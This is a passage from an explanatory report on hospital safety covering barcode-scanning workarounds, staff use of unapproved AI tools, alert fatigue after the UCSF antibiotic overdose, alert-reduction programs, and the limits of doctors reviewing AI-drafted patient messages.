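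van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, used the same observations to ask whether workarounds went with mistakes. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). In 78% of the errors, the patient did not receive a prescribed dose. In 8%, the patient received a drug nobody had ordered, and in 6% the dose was wrong.

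It is not clear how many of these errors the workarounds caused. A nurse with too many patients may both skip scans and forget doses, and the analysis plan did not list patients per nurse among the factors to adjust for. The students were to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. Most workarounds evidently do no immediate harm, but a missed dose can matter later, and 5,793 doses could easily be too few to include a rare mix-up between patients.

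### Violations or signs of a bad procedure

Many researchers treat workarounds as violations because the nurse has disabled a safeguard that the hospital installed. Others treat them as sensible adaptations by nurses who have to get drugs to patients when the equipment does not work. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found support for both views, but few of the studies had measured how workarounds affected patients.

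The Dutch results fit the second view better as an explanation of why nurses use workarounds. If carelessness or ignorance were the main cause, experience would probably make a difference. Koppel and colleagues likewise found no malice behind any of the workarounds, and some of them protect the patient. A nurse who gives an urgent drug before scanning it has made a reasonable tradeoff. The same is arguably true of a nurse who does not wake a sleeping patient to scan a wristband.

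But a good reason for a workaround does not make it safe. The nurse with the stickers used them because his cart did not fit through the door, and he still gave warfarin to the wrong person. Lichtner and Dowding suggest asking whether the workaround keeps the check. If a patient's wristband is lying on the bedside table, the nurse can ask for a name and date of birth, compare them with the band, and then scan it. That breaks the rule but still confirms who the patient is, whereas scanning a sticker in the corridor does not. Lichtner and Dowding have not tested this distinction on real wards, but it gives a manager something more useful to look for than whether the nurse followed the procedure.

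### Discipline, redesign and reporting

Punishing workarounds is the simplest response, but probably the worst general policy. Managers would have to rely mainly on the log, where they could identify nurses who record overrides but not those who scan copies of barcodes. Koppel and colleagues recommend coaching instead. In *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 studies from six countries, and eight of the studies still reported workarounds. They list comparing and reporting how well different units and nurses use scanning as one of the barriers to doing it properly.

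Kuitunen and colleagues draw on Just Culture, an approach to safety that responds differently to honest mistakes, risky choices and recklessness. Most workarounds are risky choices, for which the approach recommends removing the obstacle and any reward for the shortcut, and coaching the person about the danger. Discipline can still be appropriate when a nurse has a working scanner, a light load and a clear warning, but scans stickers anyway.

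Redesign deals directly with the causes of workarounds. One of the hospital groups that Koppel and colleagues studied replaced the batteries in all its machines. Koppel and colleagues also report that changes to the software and to hospital policy reduced several workarounds, but they give no figures. Workload is harder to fix. The 2020 Dutch paper suggests having pharmacy technicians give out drugs, but notes that this could be expensive and that technicians would know less about the patients. New equipment also brings new workarounds, so someone has to keep watching for them.

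Staff also need a way to report obstacles, but reports alone achieve little. At the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied, workarounds persisted even though nurses often reported problems, committees routinely discussed them, and the vendors knew about many of them. The researchers attribute this partly to oversight being spread across many units.

For example, if a hospital stocks 10 mg morphine syringes and the usual dose is 2 mg, the nurse has to correct the record almost every time. Neither the nurse nor the IT department can change what the pharmacy buys, and the pharmacy may never see the overrides. Scanning therefore needs an accountable owner who sees the reasons nurses enter and has the authority to change the stock, the labels or the carts. The channel should accept reports of obstacles as well as errors, because hospitals often adjust these systems only after users have reported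 errors, as van der Veen notes in the thesis.

None of these studies compared the three responses directly. The causes they found suggest that a hospital would do best to put most of its effort into redesign, led by someone who is responsible for the scanning process and hears about problems early, and to use discipline only for recklessness.

### Staff who use unapproved AI

Hospital staff now also use AI tools that their employers have not approved, often called shadow AI. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) see this as part of an old pattern. For example, clinicians photographed wounds on their own phones before hospitals had a secure way to share images. Hospitals can see even less of shadow AI than of scanning. A nurse who overrides a scan leaves a reason in the log, but a doctor who types a question into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves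 no record in the hospital's systems.

It is hard to say how many people do this. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, surveyed 1,136 US nurses in June and July 2026, and 65.3% had used generative AI for work in the past year. The survey did not cover whether their employers had approved the tools, and its respondents came from a commercial panel that may not represent all nurses. Only 47% said their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, while 32.5% said it had none and 20.5% did not know. About half of these nurses may therefore not know what counts as unapproved.

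In a Wolters Kluwer Health survey of 518 health professionals and administrators, 17% reported using an unauthorized AI tool and 40% had encountered one at work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. One in ten had used one for direct patient care. The company sells AI tools to hospitals, so it benefits if rival tools look common and dangerous. But people tend to underreport breaking rules, so the 17% could easily be too low. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people across many industries, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 44% admitted using AI against their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

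The best independent evidence on motives comes from *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 357 physicians in December 2023 and January 2024. The survey asked general questions about AI, and the researchers discovered the unapproved use only when they read the answers. The physicians mostly used ChatGPT, through personal accounts and devices. They wanted a second opinion on a diagnosis or a rare case, help with paperwork and messages to patients, and a quick way to keep up with research. Some were curious. Many described filling gaps in the hospital's own systems, much as nurses do when a scanner fails. The survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it cannot show how common the practice is, and the answers are almost three years old.

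Bans may lead people to hide the practice. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes three people who responded to a total ban by using AI on their own laptops. Another participant told their employer only vaguely how they used AI, fearing that details would lead to restrictions. This was a small group with an unusually strong need for the tools, and none of them worked on a hospital ward. But their caution suggests that staff will not report their use honestly through any channel if they expect to lose the tool.

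When hospitals offer an approved tool, many people use it. At one academic medical center, 3,913 people used a secure chatbot between December 2023 and May 2024, according to *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare*. They averaged only about six interactions, and their most common task was professional writing. Gruenig, Kriebel and colleagues surveyed users of a model that a university hospital ran on its own computers. Most respondents used it at least weekly, and 44% said it saved them half an hour or more a week. But only 91 of the 322 registered users gave complete answers, and people who liked the tool were probably more likely to respond.

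Neither study reports whether staff stopped using unapproved tools, and the survey of 48,000 people gives some reason to doubt that they did. Among employees who regularly used AI, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided. These figures total 112%, so at least 12% used both.

Rader and Brownstein, who work at Boston Children's Hospital, have argued that hospitals should follow clinicians' lead and bring the tools they want into a safe setting. They still hold that view, but now add that even well-resourced hospitals cannot keep up with the pace of new tools, and that moving quickly without openness can damage public trust. Their main example is a data platform in England's health service, from which about 60,000 patients withdrew their records over four months in 2026. This example is more relevant to patients' trust than to staff behavior.

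A hospital that wants to know whether its approved tool is replacing the others should survey staff anonymously before the launch and again some months later. The tool's usage log can't show whether staff still use the others, because it records only use of that tool.

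## The UCSF antibiotic overdose and ignored alerts

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy at UCSF's children's hospital swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets when he should have had one. The nurse scanned the tablets and they matched the order, but the order was wrong. Both the doctor who signed it and the pharmacist who approved it had dismissed an alert about the dose. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, which the blog Isegoria excerpts at length.

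### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had come in for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections, and he routinely took Septra, a common antibiotic, to prevent them. The doctor who admitted him wanted him to keep taking one double-strength tablet twice a day.

UCSF required doctors to order drugs by weight for children under 40 kg. The boy weighed 38.6 kg, so the doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, and the computer calculated a dose of 193 mg. The tablets contained 160 mg, 17% less than the calculated dose. A separate policy barred pharmacists from approving an order if the tablet differed from the calculated dose by more than 5%, so the pharmacist texted the doctor to reorder the drug as 160 mg.

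The doctor reopened the order, typed "160" and accepted it. But UCSF had set the dose box to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg, to match the weight policy, and the doctor did not change the unit. The arithmetic was now:

- 160 mg per kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg
- 6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

The order came out as 38½ tablets. Rounding 38.6 to 38.5 changes the dose by less than 0.3%, so the overdose was allowed under the 5% rule, although a single tablet had not been.

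The doctor received an alert that this was an overdose and clicked out of it. The pharmacist also received an alert and did the same, according to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* The pharmacist had asked for 160 and the order contained that number, which probably made the warning easier to dismiss.

The order then went to a $7 million robot that packs tablets into barcoded packages. The pharmacist told Wachter that UCSF had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the robot was so accurate, in a passage quoted on technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type. The nurse had doubts about the dose but set them aside. The tablets filled half a cup, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016). About six hours later the boy felt numb all over, and a senior resident noticed the dose in his chart. Staff at the city's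 poison control center had never heard of an antibiotic overdose that large. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

None of the equipment malfunctioned. The dose box showed the unit UCSF had chosen, the alerts appeared, the robot packed what the doctor had ordered, and the barcodes matched. After the pharmacist's approval, the only remaining check on whether the order made sense was the nurse's judgment.

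The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) attributes the overdose to the staff's trust in the EHR, while Wachter puts more weight on alert fatigue. Both explanations can be true, even though people who trust a computer might be expected to heed its warnings. Staff could easily have learned from experience that the computer's orders were usually right and its warnings usually irrelevant. That would explain why the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed a correct warning and the nurse accepted an incorrect order.

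The pharmacist knew the correct dose but had no authority to enter it, and the doctor who did had to use a screen with a default unit that someone else had chosen. A blank unit box would have made the doctor choose between the two units. Wachter notes that few systems leave it blank, because doctors would have to click many more times.

### How many alerts clinicians receive

By Wachter's count, UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists received 160,000, or one every 16 seconds, day and night. Monitors in intensive care added another 2.5 million a month. Wachter argues that unnecessary alerts are dangerous because they make people less likely to notice the next one that matters.

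Clinicians at other hospitals also override many drug alerts. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* reports that a 2006 review found override rates of 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

Interruptive alerts, which are pop-ups that a clinician must respond to before continuing, can take little time in total. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a large academic health system where 53,106 of these alerts appeared on inpatient wards each month. They took about 71 hours of clinicians' time a month, which is less than half of one full-time job. Clinicians therefore spent under five seconds on each alert on average,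 which is rarely enough time to read a warning and compare it with the patient's chart.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports how 20 junior doctors in Australia described responding to alerts. Many read an alert properly the first time and afterwards recognized it by its title, color or layout. One compared dismissing alerts to playing whack-a-mole. Some became more careful after a mistake but then slipped back into the habit. Recognizing alerts without reading them could explain how a doctor misses a huge overdose, because the doctor would not see whether the dose is 20% too high or 38 times too high.

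### Why override rates do not measure harm

An override rate includes both good warnings that clinicians carelessly dismissed and bad ones they were right to dismiss. To separate the two, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review the charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. Poly and colleagues collected the results, which varied widely among studies.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
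|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Overrides of allergy alerts are usually sound. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that staff had long ago recorded itching, a side effect of opioids, as an allergy, so the alert returned with every opioid order. Overrides of alerts about kidney function or older patients look more worrying. Dose alerts, the type that the doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed at UCSF, had some of the highest override rates. In most of the studies, reviewers agreed with the large majority of those overrides.

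Even clinicians who override many alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug interaction alerts from the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates. Reviewers considered 68% of those overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

An inappropriate override does not always injure the patient, because a pharmacist may catch the error or the patient may tolerate the drug. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, of which only five looked at injuries, but all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. In a study of antibiotic orders summarized by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, many overdoses with overridden alerts reached patients and caused symptoms.

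The boy's overdose would have barely changed UCSF's monthly override rate, because it involved only two overrides among about 190,000 alerts. A hospital would learn more from a short daily list of overrides in which the dose was several times the usual maximum. A pharmacist could check those orders before the drug reached the ward, and reviewers could judge a random sample of the other overrides.

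### Who gains from adding an alert

If a drug interaction harms a patient and the hospital had no alert for it, the safety committee will have to explain why. Adding an alert lets the committee show regulators that it acted, and if the same thing happens again, there will be a record that the doctor received a warning. But hundreds of clinicians will then have to take a few seconds to dismiss the alert each time it appears. If one of them misses a different warning as a result, nobody is likely to trace that error back to the committee.

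Khan and Schnipper found much of this pattern at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Between September 2023 and March 2024, they interviewed 15 clinicians who receive alerts and seven people who help design, approve or maintain them. The clinicians accepted false alarms about serious dangers but wanted fewer interruptions about everything else. They singled out sepsis alerts as unhelpful, which is also relevant to the Epic sepsis model.

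The people who governed alerts described pressure to warn about everything. Safety leaders feared a missed warning more than an unnecessary one, and some did not trust clinicians to act correctly without a pop-up. One interviewee mentioned fear of a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Alerts were also cheaper than fixing the underlying process. For example, the hospital used alerts to enforce a rule about checking patients' drug lists, when it could have hired and trained pharmacy technicians to help.

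Clinicians considered an alert successful if it changed treatment or helped the patient, while the hospital's wider administration considered it successful if it appeared when it was programmed to, much as UCSF's dose alerts did. One member of the information systems staff thought an alert accepted 20% of the time was really good.

Removing an alert was much harder than adding one. Each month the information systems team reviewed alerts that clinicians accepted 1% of the time or less. It took some of these back to the committees that had approved them, but the committees were often reluctant to retire them. The hospital had thousands of alerts and retired at most two a month, a rate at which retiring 1,000 would take more than 40 years.

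This was a small study at one hospital. Only four of the roughly 444 clinicians who were sent the first email replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Clinicians are also partly responsible for the number of alerts. According to the information systems staff, clinicians often request pop-ups because they do not know about less disruptive options, such as a flag in the chart.

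Gunma University Hospital in Japan had a similar problem. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes how departments there each added alerts for their own purposes without coordinating. One pop-up told doctors that the hospital would receive a lower payment if they prescribed seven or more drugs. Doctors ranked it the second most problematic alert. Its purpose was financial, but it interrupted doctors in the same way as a warning about a patient's safety.

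### Clickbusters at Vanderbilt

When Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville began reviewing its alerts in 2020, it had 419 of them, which appeared 488,425 times a week, according to *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022). Only 42,982 of those appearances were interruptive. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of the interruptive ones.

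The hospital's informatics center invited doctors, nurses, pharmacists and others to choose an alert and improve it, in a program called Clickbusters. Each review had ten steps:

1. Read the alert's rules and find out when it appears.
2. Check how often it appears and how often clinicians accept it.
3. Look up its history and who built it.
4. See it as users do, by reading their comments and contacting people who receive it often.
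5. Review the clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all, and look for improvements.
7. Discuss the proposed change with clinical and informatics leaders.
8. Make the change in a development copy of the EHR.
9. Test the new version and release it.
10. Monitor the results and share them.

Reviewers earned more points for alerts that were complicated or burdensome. The winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and a gift card. Some participants spent two hours on the work and others 20 or more. The organizers spent about 120 hours preparing the training material and the data.

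Some of the alerts were no longer useful. Vanderbilt Health reports that one referred patients to a defunct cardiac rehabilitation program, and another reminded staff about flu shots while the patient was under anesthesia. Reviewers also replaced a pop-up about children's high blood pressure with a marker beside the reading.

In two rounds of about three months each, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 alone. The weekly number of alert appearances fell by 71,227, or about 15%. McCoy and colleagues adjusted for changes in how often unmodified alerts appeared, which was important because the first round began as the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting hospitals.

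The result is less impressive than it first looks, partly because a single unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of the weekly reduction, or 57%. VUMC (2022) called all 71,227 alerts interruptive, which is impossible because the hospital had only 42,982 interruptive appearances a week to begin with. Many of the 71,227 were probably messages that clinicians could ignore without clicking. Vanderbilt had hoped the program would raise the share of alerts that clinicians acted on from 8% to 30%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *VUMC’s ‘Clickbusters’ program targets EHR fatigue, reduces alerts by 10%*. A 15% cut in volume could not do that alone, and McCoy and colleagues did not measure whether patients were safer.

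Still, the biggest reduction came from a primary care doctor with no certification in building alerts. Finding that alert didn't require advanced technology, but someone who understood the work had to look at it and someone with authority had to agree to turn it off. At Vanderbilt, the program's sponsors could approve some changes themselves and sent others to the relevant committees. Approvals were generally quick because reviewers had already documented their reasons.

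### Other tests of reducing alerts

*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and Dongelmans, 2024) reports a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which provides better evidence about what happens to patients. The trial limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that are dangerous in intensive care. The units switched to the shorter list at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not.

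Doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations after the change, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that the trial included 9,887 patients, that staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they did give, and that intensive care stays became shorter. The main result concerns the drugs patients received, not injuries, but it supports Wachter's argument because doctors avoided more of the dangerous combinations when they saw fewer warnings about other combinations.

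Gunma University Hospital removed two kinds of pop-up, which spared doctors about 13,000 interruptions a month. One was a payment alert about prescriptions with seven or more drugs, and the other announced a "powerful drug". Prescriptions of powerful drugs did not jump, and their share later declined slightly. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, which was statistically significant. The unpopular payment alert had therefore probably had some effect. Takizawa and colleagues saw no harm to patients, but a study of one hospital could easily miss a rare injury.

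Some interruptive alerts are worth keeping. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a pop-up for patients with bacterial sinusitis. While the alert ran silently, 7% of patients received the best antibiotic treatment, compared with 30% after clinicians could see it. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to respond. Because the study compared results before and after the change, other events may have contributed, but prescribing improved far more than supportive care, which the alert did not target.

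Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, report that reviewing alerts by hand has removed 9% to 35% of them without ill effects, but that further improvements take much more work once reviewers have found the simple ones. They asked ChatGPT for ways to improve seven of Vanderbilt's alerts. Five experts, who did not know which suggestions came from the AI, placed nine of its 36 suggestions among the best 20. On average they rated the human suggestions more useful, and one AI suggestion named a drug that does not seem to exist. The model dates from 2022, so current models would probably do better. But even a perfect list of suggestions would have achieved little at Brigham and Women's, where the team already knew which alerts clinicians ignored and could not get them retired.

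### Who should own the total

At Brigham and Women's, a committee oversaw every alert, but there was no group whose only job was to improve decision support as a whole. A change could wait a month for a committee meeting and then be referred to another committee. The hospital needed one person accountable for the total number of alerts, with the authority to retire an alert over the objection of the group that requested it. In many hospitals this could be the CMIO. That total should include warnings from predictive models, since clinicians have to read those with the same limited attention.

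Airline cockpit designers limit alerts by ranking warnings by urgency and working hard to avoid false ones. Wachter reports that well under 10% of flights have any alert. A hospital's alert rate will never be that low, because its patients are sick and its staff give thousands of drugs a day, but it can still reserve interruptions for serious dangers. Khan and Schnipper cite earlier research in which clinicians accepted more of the severe and moderate drug interaction alerts after a hospital ranked its alerts by severity.

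Alerts would be easier to retire if they expired. The group that wants an alert would name a sponsor, run the alert silently for a few weeks to count false alarms, and set a review date. The alert would lapse after that date unless the sponsor could show that it was useful. Vanderbilt University Medical Center says its informatics team already reviews every alert at least once every two years. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a small team of clinicians and analysts at the Mayo Clinic that met every two weeks to look for malfunctioning pop-ups.

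Hospitals should not use acceptance rates alone to decide which alerts to keep. Wachter recommends removing any alert that people always dismiss. That is sensible for a reminder about a defunct program, but clinicians override more than 80% of dose alerts, and the one in the UCSF overdose was correct. UCSF would have done better to stop warning about small discrepancies and to block any dose many times the maximum until a second person had confirmed it.

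An owner judged only on alert volume will also cut too many alerts. The owner should therefore rerun a test like Leapfrog's, which uses unsafe orders for invented patients, after each round of cuts. The safety committee should also be able to appeal the removal of an alert to a senior executive.

Eventually a patient will be harmed after the owner has retired a relevant alert. If the hospital then blames the owner without asking whether the decision was reasonable at the time, the next owner will have the same reason as everyone else to leave every alert on.

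## Doctors checking messages drafted by AI

Doctors override most drug alerts and are often right to. Many now also review replies to patients that AI has drafted inside the EHR. Most of these drafts are good enough to send, so a doctor can easily approve a bad one, whereas the risk with alerts is that a doctor dismisses a valid one.

### From a patient's message to a sent reply

Patients write to their doctors through a portal, which is a website or app connected to the EHR. They sent 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, as Olsen reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (2026). Office visits rose too, so the messages added to doctors' work. Clinicians at BJC HealthCare and Washington University's medical school receive more than 5 million messages a year, according to WashU IT, and use a drafting tool from Epic, a large EHR vendor.

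Suppose the woman who had a blood clot in her leg writes to her doctor a few months after going home. Her calf is sore and swollen after a long flight, and she asks whether she should rest it. The tool reads her message and relevant parts of her record, then drafts a reply. At UC San Diego Health, one of the first hospital systems to try Epic's tool, a draft usually appeared in under a minute, according to *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). The doctor then clicked either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

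An AI-drafted reply to a patient with a sore calf might express sympathy, suggest raising the leg and offer an appointment next week. The advice is fair if the calf is only sore, but a patient who has had a clot before may have another and need to be seen today. The doctor can rewrite the draft, discard it or send it unchanged.

The tool cannot send messages by itself. A director at BJC and WashU said there was "no automation without clinician approval". But a doctor can approve a draft without reading it closely. At UC San Diego, a default line told the patient that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. One draft that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce contained this line before the patient's doctor had edited it. A patient who receives an unread draft would get the same assurance as one whose doctor checked the message, much as a barcode log can record a bedside check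 that never happened.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In March 2026, Raj Ratwani, who directs a research center on human factors at MedStar Health, said that 75% of physicians miss an error in an AI-drafted message, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). His figure comes from a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in April 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and asked them to edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

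- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 doctors missed each of the four errors, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Ratwani's 75% is therefore the highest of the four miss rates, and it matches the child's case, where only five doctors caught the error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. One doctor corrected all four.

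Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so many must have edited a draft without correcting the error in it. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The study took place in one hospital system. With only 20 doctors, the true share who would miss the child's emergency could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The patients were invented, so the doctors had no history with them and could not harm them. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the study did not measure how many would have missed the same emergency when writing their own reply.

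Doctors in live pilots were also more selective. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that doctors used between 12% and 36% of drafts, depending on the site. At one site, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. Many faulty drafts were therefore probably never sent.

That protection may not last, because it came partly from doctors disliking the drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic and...* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where each came from. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5, while those from a hospital-managed system running Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit the Gemini drafts less. Models stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro are already available.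 As drafts improve, doctors will probably send more of them and edit them less.

### Why better drafts can mean weaker checks

People who watch for rare events become less likely to notice them, an effect researchers call vigilance decrement. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, links it to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly because it is usually reliable. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their simulation, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error.

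Doctors who habitually dismiss alerts and accept AI drafts will usually be right to do so. If a hospital removes irrelevant alerts, doctors have more reason to read the ones that remain, whereas improving the drafts gives them less reason to read closely.

For example, suppose that 70 of every 1,000 drafts are dangerous and doctors miss two-thirds of those, so about 47 reach patients. The vendor then improves the model until only 10 in 1,000 are dangerous, and doctors, who now rarely see a bad draft, miss nine of the 10. Patients are much safer, but almost entirely because the model improved. If a later update makes the drafts worse, the doctors may take a while to notice.

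The starting figure is roughly realistic, since Hu and colleagues describe a test on 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The drop from catching a third of the errors to catching a tenth is only an illustration.

Rarity cannot fully explain why doctors miss errors, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty and doctors still missed most of them. A draft also gives doctors an answer before they have formed their own, and an experiment with mammograms suggests that this can influence them strongly. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning,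 gives the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion.

Missing information is especially hard to spot. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, points out that the person checking has to notice what is absent. For example, advice about stomach viruses can be accurate in every sentence and still be the wrong reply to the parent of a child in a diabetic emergency.

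### The case against relying on a reviewer

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that human vigilance is too unreliable to keep AI safe, and suggested designing systems that support that vigilance. Wachter is the physician who reconstructed the UCSF overdose.

In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ analysis, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that review requirements shift responsibility for AI's safety from developers to doctors who already have too little time. They describe a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the specialist accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist rejects it, they have to document and defend that choice, and may be liable if the AI was right.

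In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the law professor Nicholson Price (2026) accepts that someone has to check whether a tool suits the patient being treated, but finds growing evidence that clinicians are poorly prepared to do this. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants regulators to eventually evaluate AI that can work safely with little clinician supervision.

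In an August 2026 JAMA essay, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that human reviewers will make care worse wherever AI is already better than doctors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their main evidence, an analysis of 106 experiments. The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person lowered the AI's performance when the AI outperformed people.

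Neal Khosla runs an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The paper also acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Still, it identifies a second way review can fail. Besides accepting bad drafts, as Biro's doctors did, an overconfident reviewer may spoil good ones. A hospital will miss these new errors if it counts only the ones its doctors catch.

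### What a reviewing doctor can add

Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it. The aim is to let hospitals adopt useful AI quickly while keeping patients safe. FDA guidance says clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation" and apply their own judgment, according to The Regulatory Review. Regulators who test a product before sale cannot know what a particular patient recently told the doctor.

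The replies at UC San Diego show why that knowledge is useful. One draft included an offer to prescribe a patient a higher dose of a drug. The doctor instead mentioned the risk of side effects and asked what the patient thought. In another reply, the doctor dropped the draft's suggestion of an elbow X-ray because an X-ray was unlikely to show much, and asked the patient to come in for an examination.

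Review can also remove most errors under the right conditions. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes made by speech recognition. The figures appear to come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined notes that professional transcriptionists had helped to correct. Those checkers had advantages over a doctor with a full inbox, because finding errors was the transcriptionists' job, errors were common, and the doctor who signed the note already knew what it should say.

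The doctors in Biro's simulation still caught about a third of the faulty drafts, so review is worth keeping, especially since Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that generative AI in primary care is often unregulated. But a catch rate that low doesn't justify dropping other checks, as UCSF did when it stopped having pharmacists inspect the robot's work.

### Four ways to strengthen review

In the short term, Price proposes giving clinicians clear, limited duties. For patient messages, a doctor might have to answer two questions before seeing the draft: does this person need care today, and does the reply involve a change in treatment? Doctors would then form their own judgment before reading the AI's reply. Other staff could handle the rest, including corrections to appointment details, which don't require a doctor. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients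 were associated with different time burdens* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study in which scheduling edits took the most time in total, while messages interpreting clinical information took the most time each.

For the riskiest messages, a hospital could have the doctor write and the AI check. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* found AI more useful as a critic of cancer guidelines than as their author. The AI flagged inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed, though only when the researchers explicitly told it to look for errors. Doctors would lose the time that AI drafting saves, so this approach makes most sense for a small share of messages.

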